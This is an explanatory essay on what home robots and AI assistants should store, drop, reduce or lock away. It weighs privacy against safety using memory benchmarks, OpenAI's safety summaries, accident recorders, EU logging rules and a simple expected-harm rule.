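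Redacting images too early can also hide a medical emergency. If software blurs every face before the AI model receives the image, the model can't see that one side of a guest's mouth is drooping, a common sign of a stroke. A home robot should therefore redact what it stores, but not everything it looks at. As with other filters, the model that examines the unredacted image should run on the device.

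If a visitor threatens the owner with a knife, the threat is a good reason to save the buffer and keep recording, and there is some legal support for doing so. Mr Ryneš had put up his camera after attacks on his family and home, and it recorded on a loop that overwrote itself. The Court denied him the household exemption, but it said the law could take account of his interest in protecting his property and his family's health and life. California, which otherwise requires everyone's consent, lets a party to a conversation record it to obtain evidence of certain crimes, including violent felonies and domestic violence.

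But the owner decides what counts as a threat. A controlling husband could mark every argument with his wife as one and build up an archive of her worst moments. This worry is realistic, since research that the EDPB commissioned from a digital sociologist found that people sometimes use smart glasses to watch each other and collect evidence.

An emergency exception therefore needs limits that the owner can't remove. The robot could say aloud that it is saving a recording, though it should stay silent if speaking would put someone in danger. It could keep the clip locked and out of the searchable memory, and delete it after 30 days unless someone has given it to the police or a lawyer. A victim might lose a useful clip to that deadline, but without it the exception would gradually become ordinary recording.

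A child at risk is the hardest exception. If a visiting boy says that his uncle hits him, a robot can save that sentence as it would save a threat. But neglect often shows only in small signs over several months, such as a child who is always hungry or wears the same clothes all week. A filter that drops everything about visitors would discard these signs before anyone could connect them, which gives storage an advantage here that no buffer can match.

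To use that advantage, the robot would have to keep a file on every child who comes to play. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 children in 1,000 are at risk, and that software reading these files would correctly flag 9 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the other children, about 50 families that had done nothing wrong would be flagged, more than five for each at-risk child it found. The robot's owner would also control the files, and in some homes the owner is the person the child needs protecting from. That owner could read and delete what the child had said.

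For these reasons, the default should probably hold for children too, with an exception for violence the robot witnesses and for anything a child says about being hurt. Those recordings should go to someone other than the adult they concern, so the manufacturer has to arrange a way to send them outside the household before selling the robot. Under this rule, the robot will miss some cases of slow neglect. Parents, neighbours and teachers can still notice them, and they can judge far better than the robot whether a hungry child has just skipped lunch.

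## What safety is lost when the agent has not kept something?

An agent can notice slow neglect only if it has kept a record. An agent that discards what it hears may also miss signs that its owner is in crisis, suggest a meal or medicine that makes someone ill, or leave investigators with no record to examine after an accident.

### Warning signs in separate conversations

Suppose someone tells a chat assistant on Monday that they can't see the point of going on. On Thursday, in a new chat, they ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Worried parents ask that question every day, so an assistant with no record of Monday's chat has little reason to treat the question as a warning sign.

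*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a separate memory made up of "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, not to personalise ordinary answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a note and how long to use it. If a note applies, ChatGPT can try to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest something safer.

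OpenAI keeps these notes because they are sensitive. Suicidal thoughts are health information, so a rule against storing anything about health would forbid the notes. Weak clues can together reveal a crisis, just as the pharmacy visits and late mornings could reveal an illness. A filter that drops such clues prevents both inferences.

OpenAI reports how much its updates raised the rate of safe responses. The figures for several conversations come from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

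| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations | 39% | 52% |

These are internal tests on deliberately hard cases, so they don't show how often the notes help in ordinary use. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. For example, if ChatGPT had responded safely in 40% of the suicide and self-harm cases before, a relative improvement of 39% would raise that to about 56%, while an improvement of 39 percentage points would raise it to 79%.

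The tests also don't isolate the effect of keeping notes, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully at the same time. In a single long conversation, the model can use warning signs in the chat without a stored note, so the 50% improvement there suggests that training alone can help a good deal. Across separate conversations, however, even a well-trained model can't use an earlier warning sign unless a record of it was kept.

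### When a safety note is wrong

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. OpenAI describes them as generally accurate, but very different sets of scores could produce an average of 4.34. About two thirds of the notes might have scored 4 and the rest 5. Or, if the lowest possible score is 1, about one in six might have scored 1 and the rest 5.

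A novelist might ask an agent how a character could die of an overdose. If the agent's note omits the novel, the agent may later respond with a helpline number when the novelist asks which painkillers are safe after a dental operation. If a mother asks about her daughter's self-harm, the note could wrongly record that the mother harms herself. A note could also understate a danger by recording a real threat as a joke.

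*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that memory can become "silently authoritative", meaning that an agent stores a passing exchange and later treats it as established knowledge. A mistake that would have ended with the conversation then affects later ones. The paper recommends keeping as little as possible and letting people review and revoke what the agent keeps. OpenAI's notes are narrow and temporary, but its announcement doesn't describe a way for users to read or correct them.

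OpenAI found no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes in everyday chats. That is reassuring for most users, but it is weaker evidence about the few people with a wrong note, because their bad experiences would hardly affect the average.

### Allergies an assistant knows but doesn't use

The usual argument for storing the owner's penicillin allergy depends on the robot recalling it at the right moment. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memory systems do this. In one of its 125 tasks, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and much later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, so a safe answer has to mention the allergy. In other tasks, a cat owner considers decorating the table with lilies, which can poison cats, or someone takes a medicine that interacts with grapefruit.

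Most memory systems search for stored notes that resemble the request. A note about nuts and a request for macarons share no words or topic, and connecting them requires knowing that macarons contain almonds. The language model could make that connection, but it receives only the notes that the search has selected.

Li and colleagues placed each fact in the middle of a long series of conversations and let 38 more sessions pass. They then asked for the fact directly and, separately, made a request whose response the fact should affect.

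| How the model received the fact | Recalled when asked (%) | Applied without prompting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Directly in front of it | Not tested | 84.0 |
| Through the best of six memory systems | 96.8 | 14.4 |
| In a profile that is always in view | 98.4 | 68.8 |

An owner who checks the robot by asking "What am I allergic to?" would therefore get the right answer and wrongly feel safe. In the six memory systems, the decisive fact reached the model in at most 12% of the requests that didn't ask for it. Some safe answers didn't depend on memory. A simple search system found the fact in 0.8% of cases but gave an acceptable answer in 9.6%, presumably because the model sometimes adds a general warning.

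With a memory system of this kind, refusing to store the allergy might reduce safety less than one would expect, at least when the danger isn't obvious from the request. A text file of up to 200 lines, which a model updated after each session and the assistant read before every answer, did much better. But with this design, the assistant sees the owner's allergies, medicines and other important facts even when it is writing to a landlord. Li and colleagues warn that such a profile increases privacy exposure, and they used it to diagnose the problem, not as a recommended design.

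The scores are low partly because of how the team chose the tasks. They discarded 700 of 1,000 candidates because the fact resembled the request too closely, so a search would do better on an ordinary mix of questions. GPT-5-mini both answered the questions and graded the answers. The scoring also didn't penalise unnecessary warnings, so an assistant could have improved its score by mentioning allergies all the time.

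In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) used a broader set of 1,000 facts and preferences and found a smaller gap. For example, they asked an assistant whether the user had seasonal allergies and, separately, asked it to plan a spring picnic. The best of 16 systems acted on only about two thirds of what it could recall. Mem0 acted on 54.6%, compared with 16.3% when the same language model read the whole history without a memory system. Facts about health were the least likely to affect the answer, followed by facts about emotions and therapy, which the systems recalled best.

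A follow-up test covered 722 cases in which Mem0 had recalled a fact but not acted on it. In 31% of them, the model gave a suitable answer once it received the right conversation, so the search had been at fault. In 53%, it needed the fact spelled out. In the remaining 16%, it failed to use the fact even when given a plain statement such as "This user has a pollen allergy". These results come from GPT-4o-mini, and newer models should make fewer such mistakes.

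### Facts mentioned in passing

People usually mention an allergy in passing, while asking for help with an e-mail or talking about lunch. In Feng and colleagues' test, Mem0 recalled 97.7% of the facts that users stated outright but only 30.9% of those they mentioned in passing. An agent can therefore lose safety information even if it has no privacy filter.

Running an assistant on the owner's own device keeps conversations off a company's servers, but it can make this kind of forgetting worse. A language model keeps a working record of everything in the conversation, and on a small device that record can outgrow the available memory. Software then compresses the record by discarding the parts that seem least important. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, tested this with 100 invented conversations in which users mentioned facts such as an allergy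 or an emergency contact among everyday requests. The model recalled 97% of the facts with the full record, but only 0% or 1%, depending on the compression method, when the software kept a fifth of it.

Compression looked much safer in earlier tests because the software had access to the final question while it selected what to keep. With that advantage, the best methods recalled more than 80% of the facts. A real assistant has to compress a conversation before the user asks a later question about it, and a privacy filter has the same problem. Recall improved when more of the record was kept, but a large share was needed. The best method recalled 43% of the facts when it kept 40% of the record, and 80% when it kept 60%.

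In 196 of 198 failures, the model asked the user for the missing fact, and it never invented a different drug or contact. The loss is therefore easy to repair if the user is awake and knows the answer. However, the final question in these tests directly called for the missing fact, whereas a request for macarons gives an assistant much less reason to ask about allergies.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a separate store of important facts, with the same model choosing what to save. This recovered the allergy in 51% of cases. The other 49% are false drops, which occurred even though the model's task was to save important facts. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an assistant confirm what it saves, for example with "noted, allergic to penicillin", so that the user can correct the record immediately.

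A robot that opens doors and helps people to walk also needs to remember who may come in and when someone has fallen. Suppose the owner said in June that her brother must not come in, and in September a man at the door asks the robot to open it. "Please open the door" doesn't resemble a note about a family quarrel, so a search for similar notes might miss it. The robot would also need a template of the brother's face to recognise him, although a rule to open the door only to people on a list would protect the owner without that template. One stumble may mean nothing, but a doctor would want to know about three in two months. A robot that deletes each fall as health information can't report that pattern. A list of dates would be enough, and it requires no video.

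### A home robot and a returning illness

*How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) studies what a robot loses when it keeps summaries instead of its original observations. In the simulated households, one resident falls ill and stays at home for ten days, so a glass usually found in the kitchen is by the bed during the day. The robot is not told about the illness, and has to find objects such as mugs, chargers and water bottles by looking in up to three rooms.

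Some versions of the robot kept a sighting history, which lists where and when the robot saw each object. Others kept only summaries that a language model revised every night. The table shows the results for ten households over 31 days, with 2,480 questions for each version.

| What the robot kept | First room right (%) | Found within three rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sighting history and summaries | 85.6 | 96.6 |
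| Sighting history only | 85.2 | 95.9 |
| A list of rooms for each object, most recent first | 82.1 | 95.0 |
| Summaries only | 77.0 | 86.9 |
| Summaries only, in a different format | 76.0 | 85.3 |

Adding summaries to the history made no measurable difference. The list of rooms, which used no language model, also beat the summaries, though partly because the robot updated the list after every search but updated the summaries only at night.

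The history was more useful when the illness returned. In a longer run with three households, with the history available, accuracy on objects that had changed rooms fell by 47 points on the first day of the first illness but by only 25 on the first day of the second. With summaries alone, it fell by 51 points and then 48. Deleting all sightings from the first illness removed the simple list's whole advantage the second time and part of the language model's.

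The summaries failed because the model hadn't identified what would matter later. A week after the resident recovered, the robots held 426 notes about where objects had gone during the illness, but none mentioned the illness itself. In eight further runs, the researchers told the model about the illness in advance. It predicted the right rooms for most of the objects, but in seven of those runs it later dropped the explanation from its notes.

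This study tested how well the robot found things, but it didn't test safety. The homes were simulated, the robot recognised every object perfectly, and the results for the second illness come from only three households. Looking in the wrong room first is a bigger problem when the object is an inhaler than when it is a mug, but the study didn't include emergencies.

The sighting history is also a detailed record of household life. Each time the robot looked into a room, it recorded the objects there, the time and the names of the residents present. For ten days, one man stayed at home and his glass stood on his nightstand from morning to afternoon, so anyone who read the history could guess that he was ill. The history takes up less than 75 kilobytes a day, so a manufacturer has no reason to delete it to save on storage costs.

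### Evidence after an accident

Suppose the robot is carrying a pan of hot water across the kitchen and spills it on Marta. The owner thinks Marta stepped in the robot's way, and Marta thinks the robot swerved. Without a record from the robot, investigators have only these two accounts.

Winfield and Jirotka's *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) proposed equipping robots with the equivalent of a flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and the robot's internal state so that investigators could find out how and why an accident happened and who was responsible. Winfield told The Guardian that without such a log it would be "more or less impossible to tell what happened" (quoted in Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an "Ethical Black Box"*).

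Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) later tried out the process in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, in which volunteers acted out an accident involving a wearable robot. Other volunteers then interviewed the injured person and the witnesses, and compared their accounts with the recorder's data to try to establish what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. The exercise shows how an investigation could use a recorder, but it doesn't measure how much the investigators would have missed without one.

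This kind of recorder doesn't need to keep a long history. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a device that overwrites its oldest data, as recorders in vehicles do. An aircraft's recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. After an accident, someone would preserve the robot's buffer, like the buffer that would help paramedics if Marta had a seizure. A household could therefore refuse long-term storage of its conversations and still have evidence about the spilled water.

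A recorder that regularly overwrites its data works less well for harm that people discover late. If a robot gave its owner the wrong tablets for three weeks, a recorder with a day's capacity would have overwritten nearly all the evidence. Investigators would need a longer log of which tablets the robot handed over and when, and that log is health information.

Even a short recording can be intrusive. If a kitchen robot takes spoken instructions, a misheard word could cause an accident. Investigators would then want the audio, which would also contain whatever else people were saying in the room. Designers have to decide before any accident what such a device must record, how often, over what period, and how to keep the data private. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) called for research into these questions.

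### What European law requires companies to log

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, so that companies and authorities can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 19 normally requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the systems, but not on a private person using a robot at home.

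None of these duties applies yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the first high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set later dates. It is separate from the data protection amendments, which are still under negotiation.

Robots may also fall under the Machinery Regulation, which has its own logging rules in Annex III. The regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

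| Law and type of system | What the log covers | How long | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, listed uses such as emotion recognition | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | At least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, safety parts of products such as toys and medical devices | The same | At least six months | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation, control systems in general | Interventions and new versions of safety software | Five years after the upload | 20 January 2027 |
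| Machinery Regulation, autonomous machines whose behaviour can change through learning | Data on the safety software's decisions | One year after collection | 20 January 2027 |

The 2026 regulation also removed machinery from most of the AI Act's high-risk rules, to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of requirements. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that Article 3 of the 2026 regulation obliges the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including the AI Act's rules on keeping logs. Those additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

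Many of these duties might not apply to a home robot. The Machinery Regulation leaves most household appliances to other product laws, so whether it covers a given robot depends on how regulators classify the robot. An ordinary chat assistant isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, although a robot that infers its owner's emotions from their face or voice may be. The Act's high-risk rules also don't cover a system that was on the market before those rules start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly.

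Where the duties apply, they mainly concern the machine's behaviour. The 2026 regulation describes safety functions as those intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and it excludes features that only assist the user or add convenience. Software that stops the robot from hitting people would count, but the robot's memory of dinner conversations would not, so a manufacturer can't use these rules to justify storing Marta's diagnosis. Logs from the collision software could still show her in the kitchen if they include camera images.

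### Would people confide less?

If people know that an assistant keeps notes about suicidal remarks, some may stop making them. Mayer-Schönberger's argument about self-censorship applies strongly here, because the people with the most to say may also have the most to fear from a record. If someone stays silent on Monday, the assistant can't offer help that day and has no earlier warning to use on Thursday.

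There is little direct evidence on how often this would happen. *Not Forgotten* (Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues, 2026) examines a related question using a humanoid robot head called Kim. Participants filled in a questionnaire on topics such as their hobby and favourite comfort food. A week later, they watched two videos of Kim answering the same six prompts. In one, Kim gave general answers, such as suggesting pizza. In the other, it used the participant's questionnaire answers, for example by suggesting ramen and mentioning that this was their usual comfort meal.

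The 43 participants, most of them students, rated the version with memory as warmer and more trustworthy, and no more disturbing. People evidently don't find every sign of memory intrusive. But a taste for ramen isn't sensitive information, and the participants were watching videos, not deciding whether to confide in the robot. OpenAI's finding about everyday chats doesn't answer the question either, because it concerns the quality of responses, not what people choose to disclose. A better test would be to tell only some users about the safety notes and compare what each group later confides.

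### Warnings in other hands

A stored warning can also reach people the user never meant to tell, including the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems flag conversations that may involve violence, and that trained staff then read them in context, including relevant behaviour over time. If the staff find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies law enforcement. The user doesn't need to have named a target, a method and a time. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may also receive a notification if reviewers see signs of acute distress.

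OpenAI doesn't say whether its safety summaries are used in these reviews. Someone a user has threatened would want them used, and would have a strong argument for keeping them. But a user who wrote something in anger, or whose summary is wrong, could face a police visit because of it. If the same summaries inform both ChatGPT's responses and these reviews, a designer can't evaluate them only by how well ChatGPT responds.

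The danger from insurers and employers is more speculative, though their motives are clear. Dates of falls that help a doctor would also help an insurer that wants to raise a premium or dispute a claim. An employer in a lawsuit might ask for notes about an employee's state of mind. A promise to delete notes after a set time doesn't rule this out, because a court can order a company to keep them, as one did when it stopped OpenAI from erasing deleted chats. The 2026 regulation also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to retain data needed to check their compliance, but the office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of that regulation.

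An accident log that shows how a robot moved before it spilled water may also show that its owner was drunk. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers keep the required data only to show authorities that a machine meets the safety rules. That restriction doesn't cover the robot's ordinary memory store, where a note about the owner's drinking could remain long after the investigation.

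## How can a designer decide what to drop, reduce or lock away?

A robot's note about its owner's drinking might help a doctor or hurt the owner in court. To decide whether the robot should keep it, a designer has to weigh how likely each outcome is and how much harm is at stake.

### A rule for one item

Four quantities are enough for a simple rule:

- p is the chance that the robot will later need the item to act safely;
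- B is the harm that having the item would then prevent;
- q is the chance that the item leaks, or that someone misuses it, while the robot has it;
- H is the harm that a leak or misuse would do.

Keeping the item prevents an expected harm of pB and causes an expected harm of qH. The robot should therefore drop it when qH is greater than pB.

A reduced version keeps a share b of the benefit and a share h of the harm, so it is worth bpB − hqH. To decide whether to reduce an item, a designer can apply the same rule to only the detail that would be removed. Removing that detail is right if keeping it would cause more expected harm than it prevents, or q(1 − h)H > p(1 − b)B. Reducing works best when the harmful detail isn't needed for safety. For example, after a fall, a doctor needs to know whether the patient hit her head, but not what she was wearing.

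*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) formalizes this idea by proving that, for a given question, an agent can treat several histories as one exactly when a single action is close enough to the best for all of them. For example, an agent can record two falls the same way if they differ only in the patient's clothes, but it has to distinguish a penicillin allergy from an aspirin allergy because the right drug for one patient could harm the other. The proof is about saving memory, not protecting privacy, and it assumes that the designer knows the question in advance, but it still identifies which details a robot can discard with little loss of safety.

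A lock lowers the chance of a leak but sometimes keeps the item from someone who needs it. If the lock opens in time with probability a and multiplies the chance of a leak by a fraction c, the locked item is worth apB − cqH.

### Four items in a home-care robot

Suppose a robot looks after an elderly woman who lives alone. The numbers in the next table are invented. The probabilities cover one year, and harm runs from 1 point for a nuisance to 1,000 for a life-threatening injury.

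| Item | p | B | q | H | Reduced version | Share of B kept | Share of H kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 2% | 20 | 0.5% | 100 | Last four digits | 0% | 0% |
| A visitor's talk of her divorce | 0.1% | 200 | 5% | 100 | "A visitor came on Tuesday" | 0% | 2% |
| The resident's penicillin allergy | 5% | 1,000 | 10% | 10 | "A drug allergy" | 10% | 50% |
| Video of the resident's fall | 30% | 100 | 2% | 400 | A written note and a moving stick figure | 80% | 10% |

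Suppose also that a lock opens in time in 19 cases out of 20 and halves the chance of a leak, roughly as the release rule did in Goel and colleagues' test. For the fall video, pB is 30 and qH is 8, so keeping it whole and unlocked is worth 30 − 8 = 22 points, while locking it is worth 28.5 − 4 = 24.5. Each cell in the next table gives the value with the assumed q, then with q doubled. Dropping an item is always worth 0.

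| Item | Keep whole | Lock | Reduce | Best choice | Best if q doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | −0.1, −0.6 | 0.1, −0.1 | 0, 0 | Lock | Drop or reduce |
| Divorce | −4.8, −9.8 | −2.3, −4.8 | −0.1, −0.2 | Drop | Drop |
| Allergy | 49, 48 | 47, 46.5 | 4.5, 4 | Keep whole | Keep whole |
| Fall video | 22, 14 | 24.5, 20.5 | 23.2, 22.4 | Lock | Reduce |

Two of the four choices change. The change hardly matters for the card number, because the options differ by less than a point and the resident can read the number out again.

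The divorce is an easy case. The robot would need the information only if, say, a violent husband came to the door looking for the visitor. A robot that never tells callers who is in the house would protect her just as well, without recording anything about her marriage.

Locking the allergy away would do harm, because a lock that fails to open one time in twenty loses 2.5 points, while leaving the allergy unlocked risks only 1 point. The benefit also depends on whether the robot uses the stored fact. The best memory system in Li and colleagues' test applied a stored fact without prompting about 14% of the time. At that rate, pB would fall from 50 to about 7. Keeping the allergy on record would still be right, but fixing the search would do more for the resident's safety than any decision about storage.

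The fall video is the hardest of the four, and care homes already face this choice. *Reduction in Fall Rate in Dementia Managed Care Through Video Incident Review* describes a 2016 pilot in a Californian home for people with dementia, where most falls have no witness. Cameras filmed 16 falls in three months, and staff used the replays to judge how serious the falls and injuries were. *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection* describes a later study of six homes, where cameras covered the bedrooms, but not the bathrooms, of residents who had agreed along with their families. *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* describes a system closer to the stick figure. It used a depth camera, which measures how far away things are, and processed the images locally to analyse posture and movement.

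### Neither mistake can be undone

One objection to the rule is that it simply adds up harms, although neither a false drop nor a leak can be undone.

In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) calculated how cautious an agent should be about deleting memories when it can't undo a deletion but can later reconsider what it kept. The best rule deletes an item only if its estimated value is clearly below zero. The margin grows with the ratio of future requests the item could help with to those before the next review. If that ratio is 10, their formula requires an estimate about 0.9 standard errors below zero. In one experiment, this caution cut the number of needed memories the agent deleted from 27 to 6.

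Behnam and Wang count only how useful a memory is for tasks. Once leaks count too, keeping an item can also do permanent harm. But dropping an item is permanent at once, whereas the robot can still drop a kept item until it leaks. If the chance of a leak is 5% per year, keeping an item for one more day adds a risk of about 0.014%. A short wait is therefore reasonable if the robot is likely to learn something that settles whether to keep the item. Waiting is pointless for the visitor's divorce, since nobody is going to tell the robot more about it.

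*Beyond Heuristics* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that software estimate the value and uncertainty of each proposed addition or deletion, and possibly block deletions that are too uncertain. For visitors, a designer could instead block uncertain additions. The paper offers a framework but no tested algorithm, so it is unclear how well software could make these estimates.

### One person benefits and another is harmed

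The rule also adds up harms and benefits regardless of who they fall on. Suppose knowing about the divorce became more useful to the resident, so that pB rose to 6 while qH stayed at 5. The rule would then favour keeping the information, with a net gain of 1 point, but the resident would gain 6 and the visitor would lose 5. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a spoken memory assistant, points out that the memory of such an assistant holds information that belongs partly to people who aren't its users.

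A designer can deal with much of this by doing the calculation separately for each person. The robot would keep an item only if everyone it would leave worse off has agreed to it. The visitor's divorce fails that test, whatever the total for everyone combined. Marta's epilepsy might pass, because the record would help her if she had a seizure in the kitchen. She is the best judge of whether keeping it would leave her better off, so the robot should ask her.

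A strict veto can be too strong. If a visitor mentions that she has flu, the resident may be in real danger, while the visitor would suffer little if the fact got out. A reduced note, "someone with flu was here on Tuesday", gives the resident nearly all the benefit. When no reduced note is enough, as with threats and violence, the designer needs a narrow exception like those for emergencies, though this will still be somewhat unfair to the person recorded.

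### Nobody knows the probabilities

The most practical objection is that p and q are mostly guesses. Behnam and Wang found that a designer can't estimate p from records of which memories an agent has used, because an agent can't use a memory that its search never finds. On two standard sets of questions about long conversations, the search never retrieved 54% and 67% of the memories that the answers required, so records of past use would make those memories look worthless. They also found that no single score calculated from past questions could predict a memory's value for new ones, as the correlation never exceeded 0.10.

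Estimates of q are no better. Many leaks go unnoticed, and rates measured on invented users may not apply to a real household.

The choice between keeping and dropping depends only on two ratios, and dropping is right when q/p is greater than B/H. For the allergy, B is 100 times H, so dropping it would be right only if a leak were more than 100 times as likely as a need for the information. For the divorce, B is only twice H and the assumed q is 50 times p, so dropping it is right. A designer could be wrong by a factor of ten about either item and still make the right choice.

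The fall video is different because doubling q changes the answer. A designer who can't tell which value is right can compare how many points each mistake would lose. If q is 2%, reducing the video loses 1.3 points. If q is 4%, locking it loses 1.9 points. Reducing is slightly safer, and its advantage grows if q is above 4%.

Even with better estimates, the rule would still have a problem because it is applied to one item at a time. The harm from a leaked note about a pharmacy visit, for example, depends on what else is in the memory store. A designer should also apply the rule to groups of records, such as a month of notes about when the resident comes and goes.

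### Buffers and expiry dates

A robot can put off the decision by saving its buffer only when triggered. The wearable in *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) captures short clips in response to events by default, and processes them only on devices the user owns.

The Californian pilot shows how much video a trigger could avoid storing. Its 43 cameras would record about 95,000 hours if they ran day and night for the three months. A perfect trigger that saved two and a half minutes around each of the 16 falls would keep 40 minutes. Even with one false alarm per camera per day, the system would keep about 165 hours, or less than 0.2% of the total.

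The trigger is itself a filter, so it can fail as other filters do. If the software misses a fall behind the sofa, new video soon overwrites the evidence. Triggers also suit sudden events and miss gradual changes, such as a resident eating a little less each week.

Expiry dates limit how long a mistake can do harm. *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (2026) suggests deleting raw recordings on a rolling basis, for example within 24 hours. *PREP* (2026), a memory system for first-person video, discards each clip after converting it to text. Its ethics statement still advises limiting how long the text is kept.

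An expiry date would change the best choice for the fall video. If the risk of a leak is spread evenly over the year, keeping the video for only 30 days reduces the expected harm from 8 points to 0.7. If 90% of the benefit comes in that month, while a doctor is working out what happened, keeping the whole video for the month without a lock is worth 26.3 points, more than any option in the table. Replacing it with the note and stick figure for the rest of the year brings the total to about 28. This combination remains the best choice if q doubles.

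How long to keep an item depends on what it is. An allergy usually lasts for years, so when its expiry date arrives, the robot should ask the resident to confirm it, not delete it. When an item does expire, every copy has to be deleted. *ECHO* (2026), which describes a memory system designed for auditing, requires deletion to include derived indexes and cached copies, and warns against letting audit records become a way to keep sensitive material forever. A court's preservation order can override any expiry date.

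### Logs that take two people to open

Some records are worth keeping only for an investigation, such as the robot's movements before it spilled hot water. A designer can seal such a log so that no single person can read it alone.

The software encrypts the log and splits the key into two parts. Suppose the key were the single digit 7. The software would pick a random digit, say 4, for the resident, and give the remaining 3 to an independent advocate. Adding the two digits and keeping only the last digit of the sum recovers the key. Neither person can work out the key alone, because either digit alone leaves all ten possible keys equally likely. Real keys are much longer but can be split the same way.

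Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of misusing the log if able to, and a 95% chance of being available when an investigator needs it. If there are two holders who act independently, and both must take part to open the log, the chance of misuse is 1%, but the chance of opening it when needed is only 90%. With three holders, any two of whom can open the log, those chances rise to 2.8% and 99%.

The people who hold parts of the key may not be independent, though. A controlling son who manages his mother's phone and arranges her care could end up with two parts. Giving a part to a visitor who appears in the recording would protect that visitor better than any promise from the owner. But sealed logs can't help with everyday safety, because the robot can't consult them during tasks such as choosing a recipe. There seems to be no published trial of such logs in a household agent.

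### Counting sensitivity against an item

A robot with limited memory has to delete something whenever the store is full, and it can take sensitivity into account when it chooses. Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, gives each item a score:

score = (utility − λ × sensitivity) ÷ token cost

Utility estimates how useful the item is, based on signs such as how recently the agent used it and how closely it relates to current goals. Sensitivity runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets its weight in the score. Token cost is the length of the item in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. When the store exceeds its limit, the agent removes the items with the lowest scores.

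The numerator resembles pB − qH, with λ setting the weight of privacy relative to usefulness, but it has no separate term for how likely a leak is or whom it would hurt. Dividing by length also favours longer versions of the items that the agent ought to remove first. Suppose λ is 1 and the divorce has a utility of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 0.9. A full account of 40 tokens scores −0.02, while a summary of 10 tokens scores −0.08. The agent would therefore delete the summary and keep the full account.

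Alqithami also proposes a simpler rule for privacy:

removal priority = sensitivity × age × (1 − importance)

After 100 days, an allergy with a sensitivity of 0.8 and an importance of 0.95 has a priority of 4. The divorce, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and an importance of 0.1, has a priority of 81, so it would be removed first. On the day the visitor speaks, however, the divorce has an age of zero and therefore a priority of zero. Neither formula removes anything until the store is full, which may never happen in a robot with plenty of storage.

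Alqithami tested six ways of forgetting in 300 simulated runs, with memory limits from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The results table covers five of them. The overall score combines coherence, completed goals, social recall, privacy and cost. The privacy score is the share of risky moments that passed without a violation.

| What the agent removed | Overall score | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|
| Random items | 0.635 | 0.722 |
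| The oldest items | 0.602 | 0.752 |
| The least important items | 0.601 | 0.737 |
| The items it had gone longest without using | 0.590 | 0.780 |
| A mixture of methods ("Hybrid") | 0.589 | 0.768 |

The paper's abstract describes Hybrid as the best method, with an overall score of about 0.911, but in the results table it comes last, with 0.589. Random deletion came first partly because it uses few resources, which raises its overall score. The differences in privacy are small enough to be due to chance.

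The study reports no comparison of the same method with and without the sensitivity penalty, so it can't show whether the penalty protects anyone. The penalty is still a sensible way to clear out old material, but it can't replace a filter for new material, because a guest's secret could stay in the store for months before the agent needs the space.

### Consent, access control and deletion

*MEMORA* (Yu, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026) relies more on people's decisions than on a formula. The system builds a memory from first-person video so that a robot can plan tasks around someone's belongings and habits. The test used 45 hours of kitchen recordings from 18 people. An editing step cuts the number of records about objects by a factor of about 18, but it removes repetition, not sensitive material.

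For any real use, Yu and colleagues call for at least four safeguards:

- informed consent, including consent to later uses such as controlling a robot;
- access control, with storage on the device or end-to-end encryption where feasible;
- a way for each person to inspect and delete their memories;
- no sharing of one person's memories with other users.

They regard these as binding conditions for deployment, but implementing them is outside the paper's scope. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanoid robots, has similar requirements for consent and inspection, and adds that operators should state how long they keep memories and when they delete them.

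These safeguards mostly suit the person the memory belongs to. The resident can agree, look through the records and delete the fall video. Yu and colleagues also discourage building a memory of anyone without that person's ongoing consent. That would cover the visitor, but none of their four safeguards would stop the robot from recording her divorce. *PREP* suggests one way to prevent this. It lets the owner describe in plain language what should enter the memory, so a household could leave out other people's speech, although nobody has yet tested that setting.

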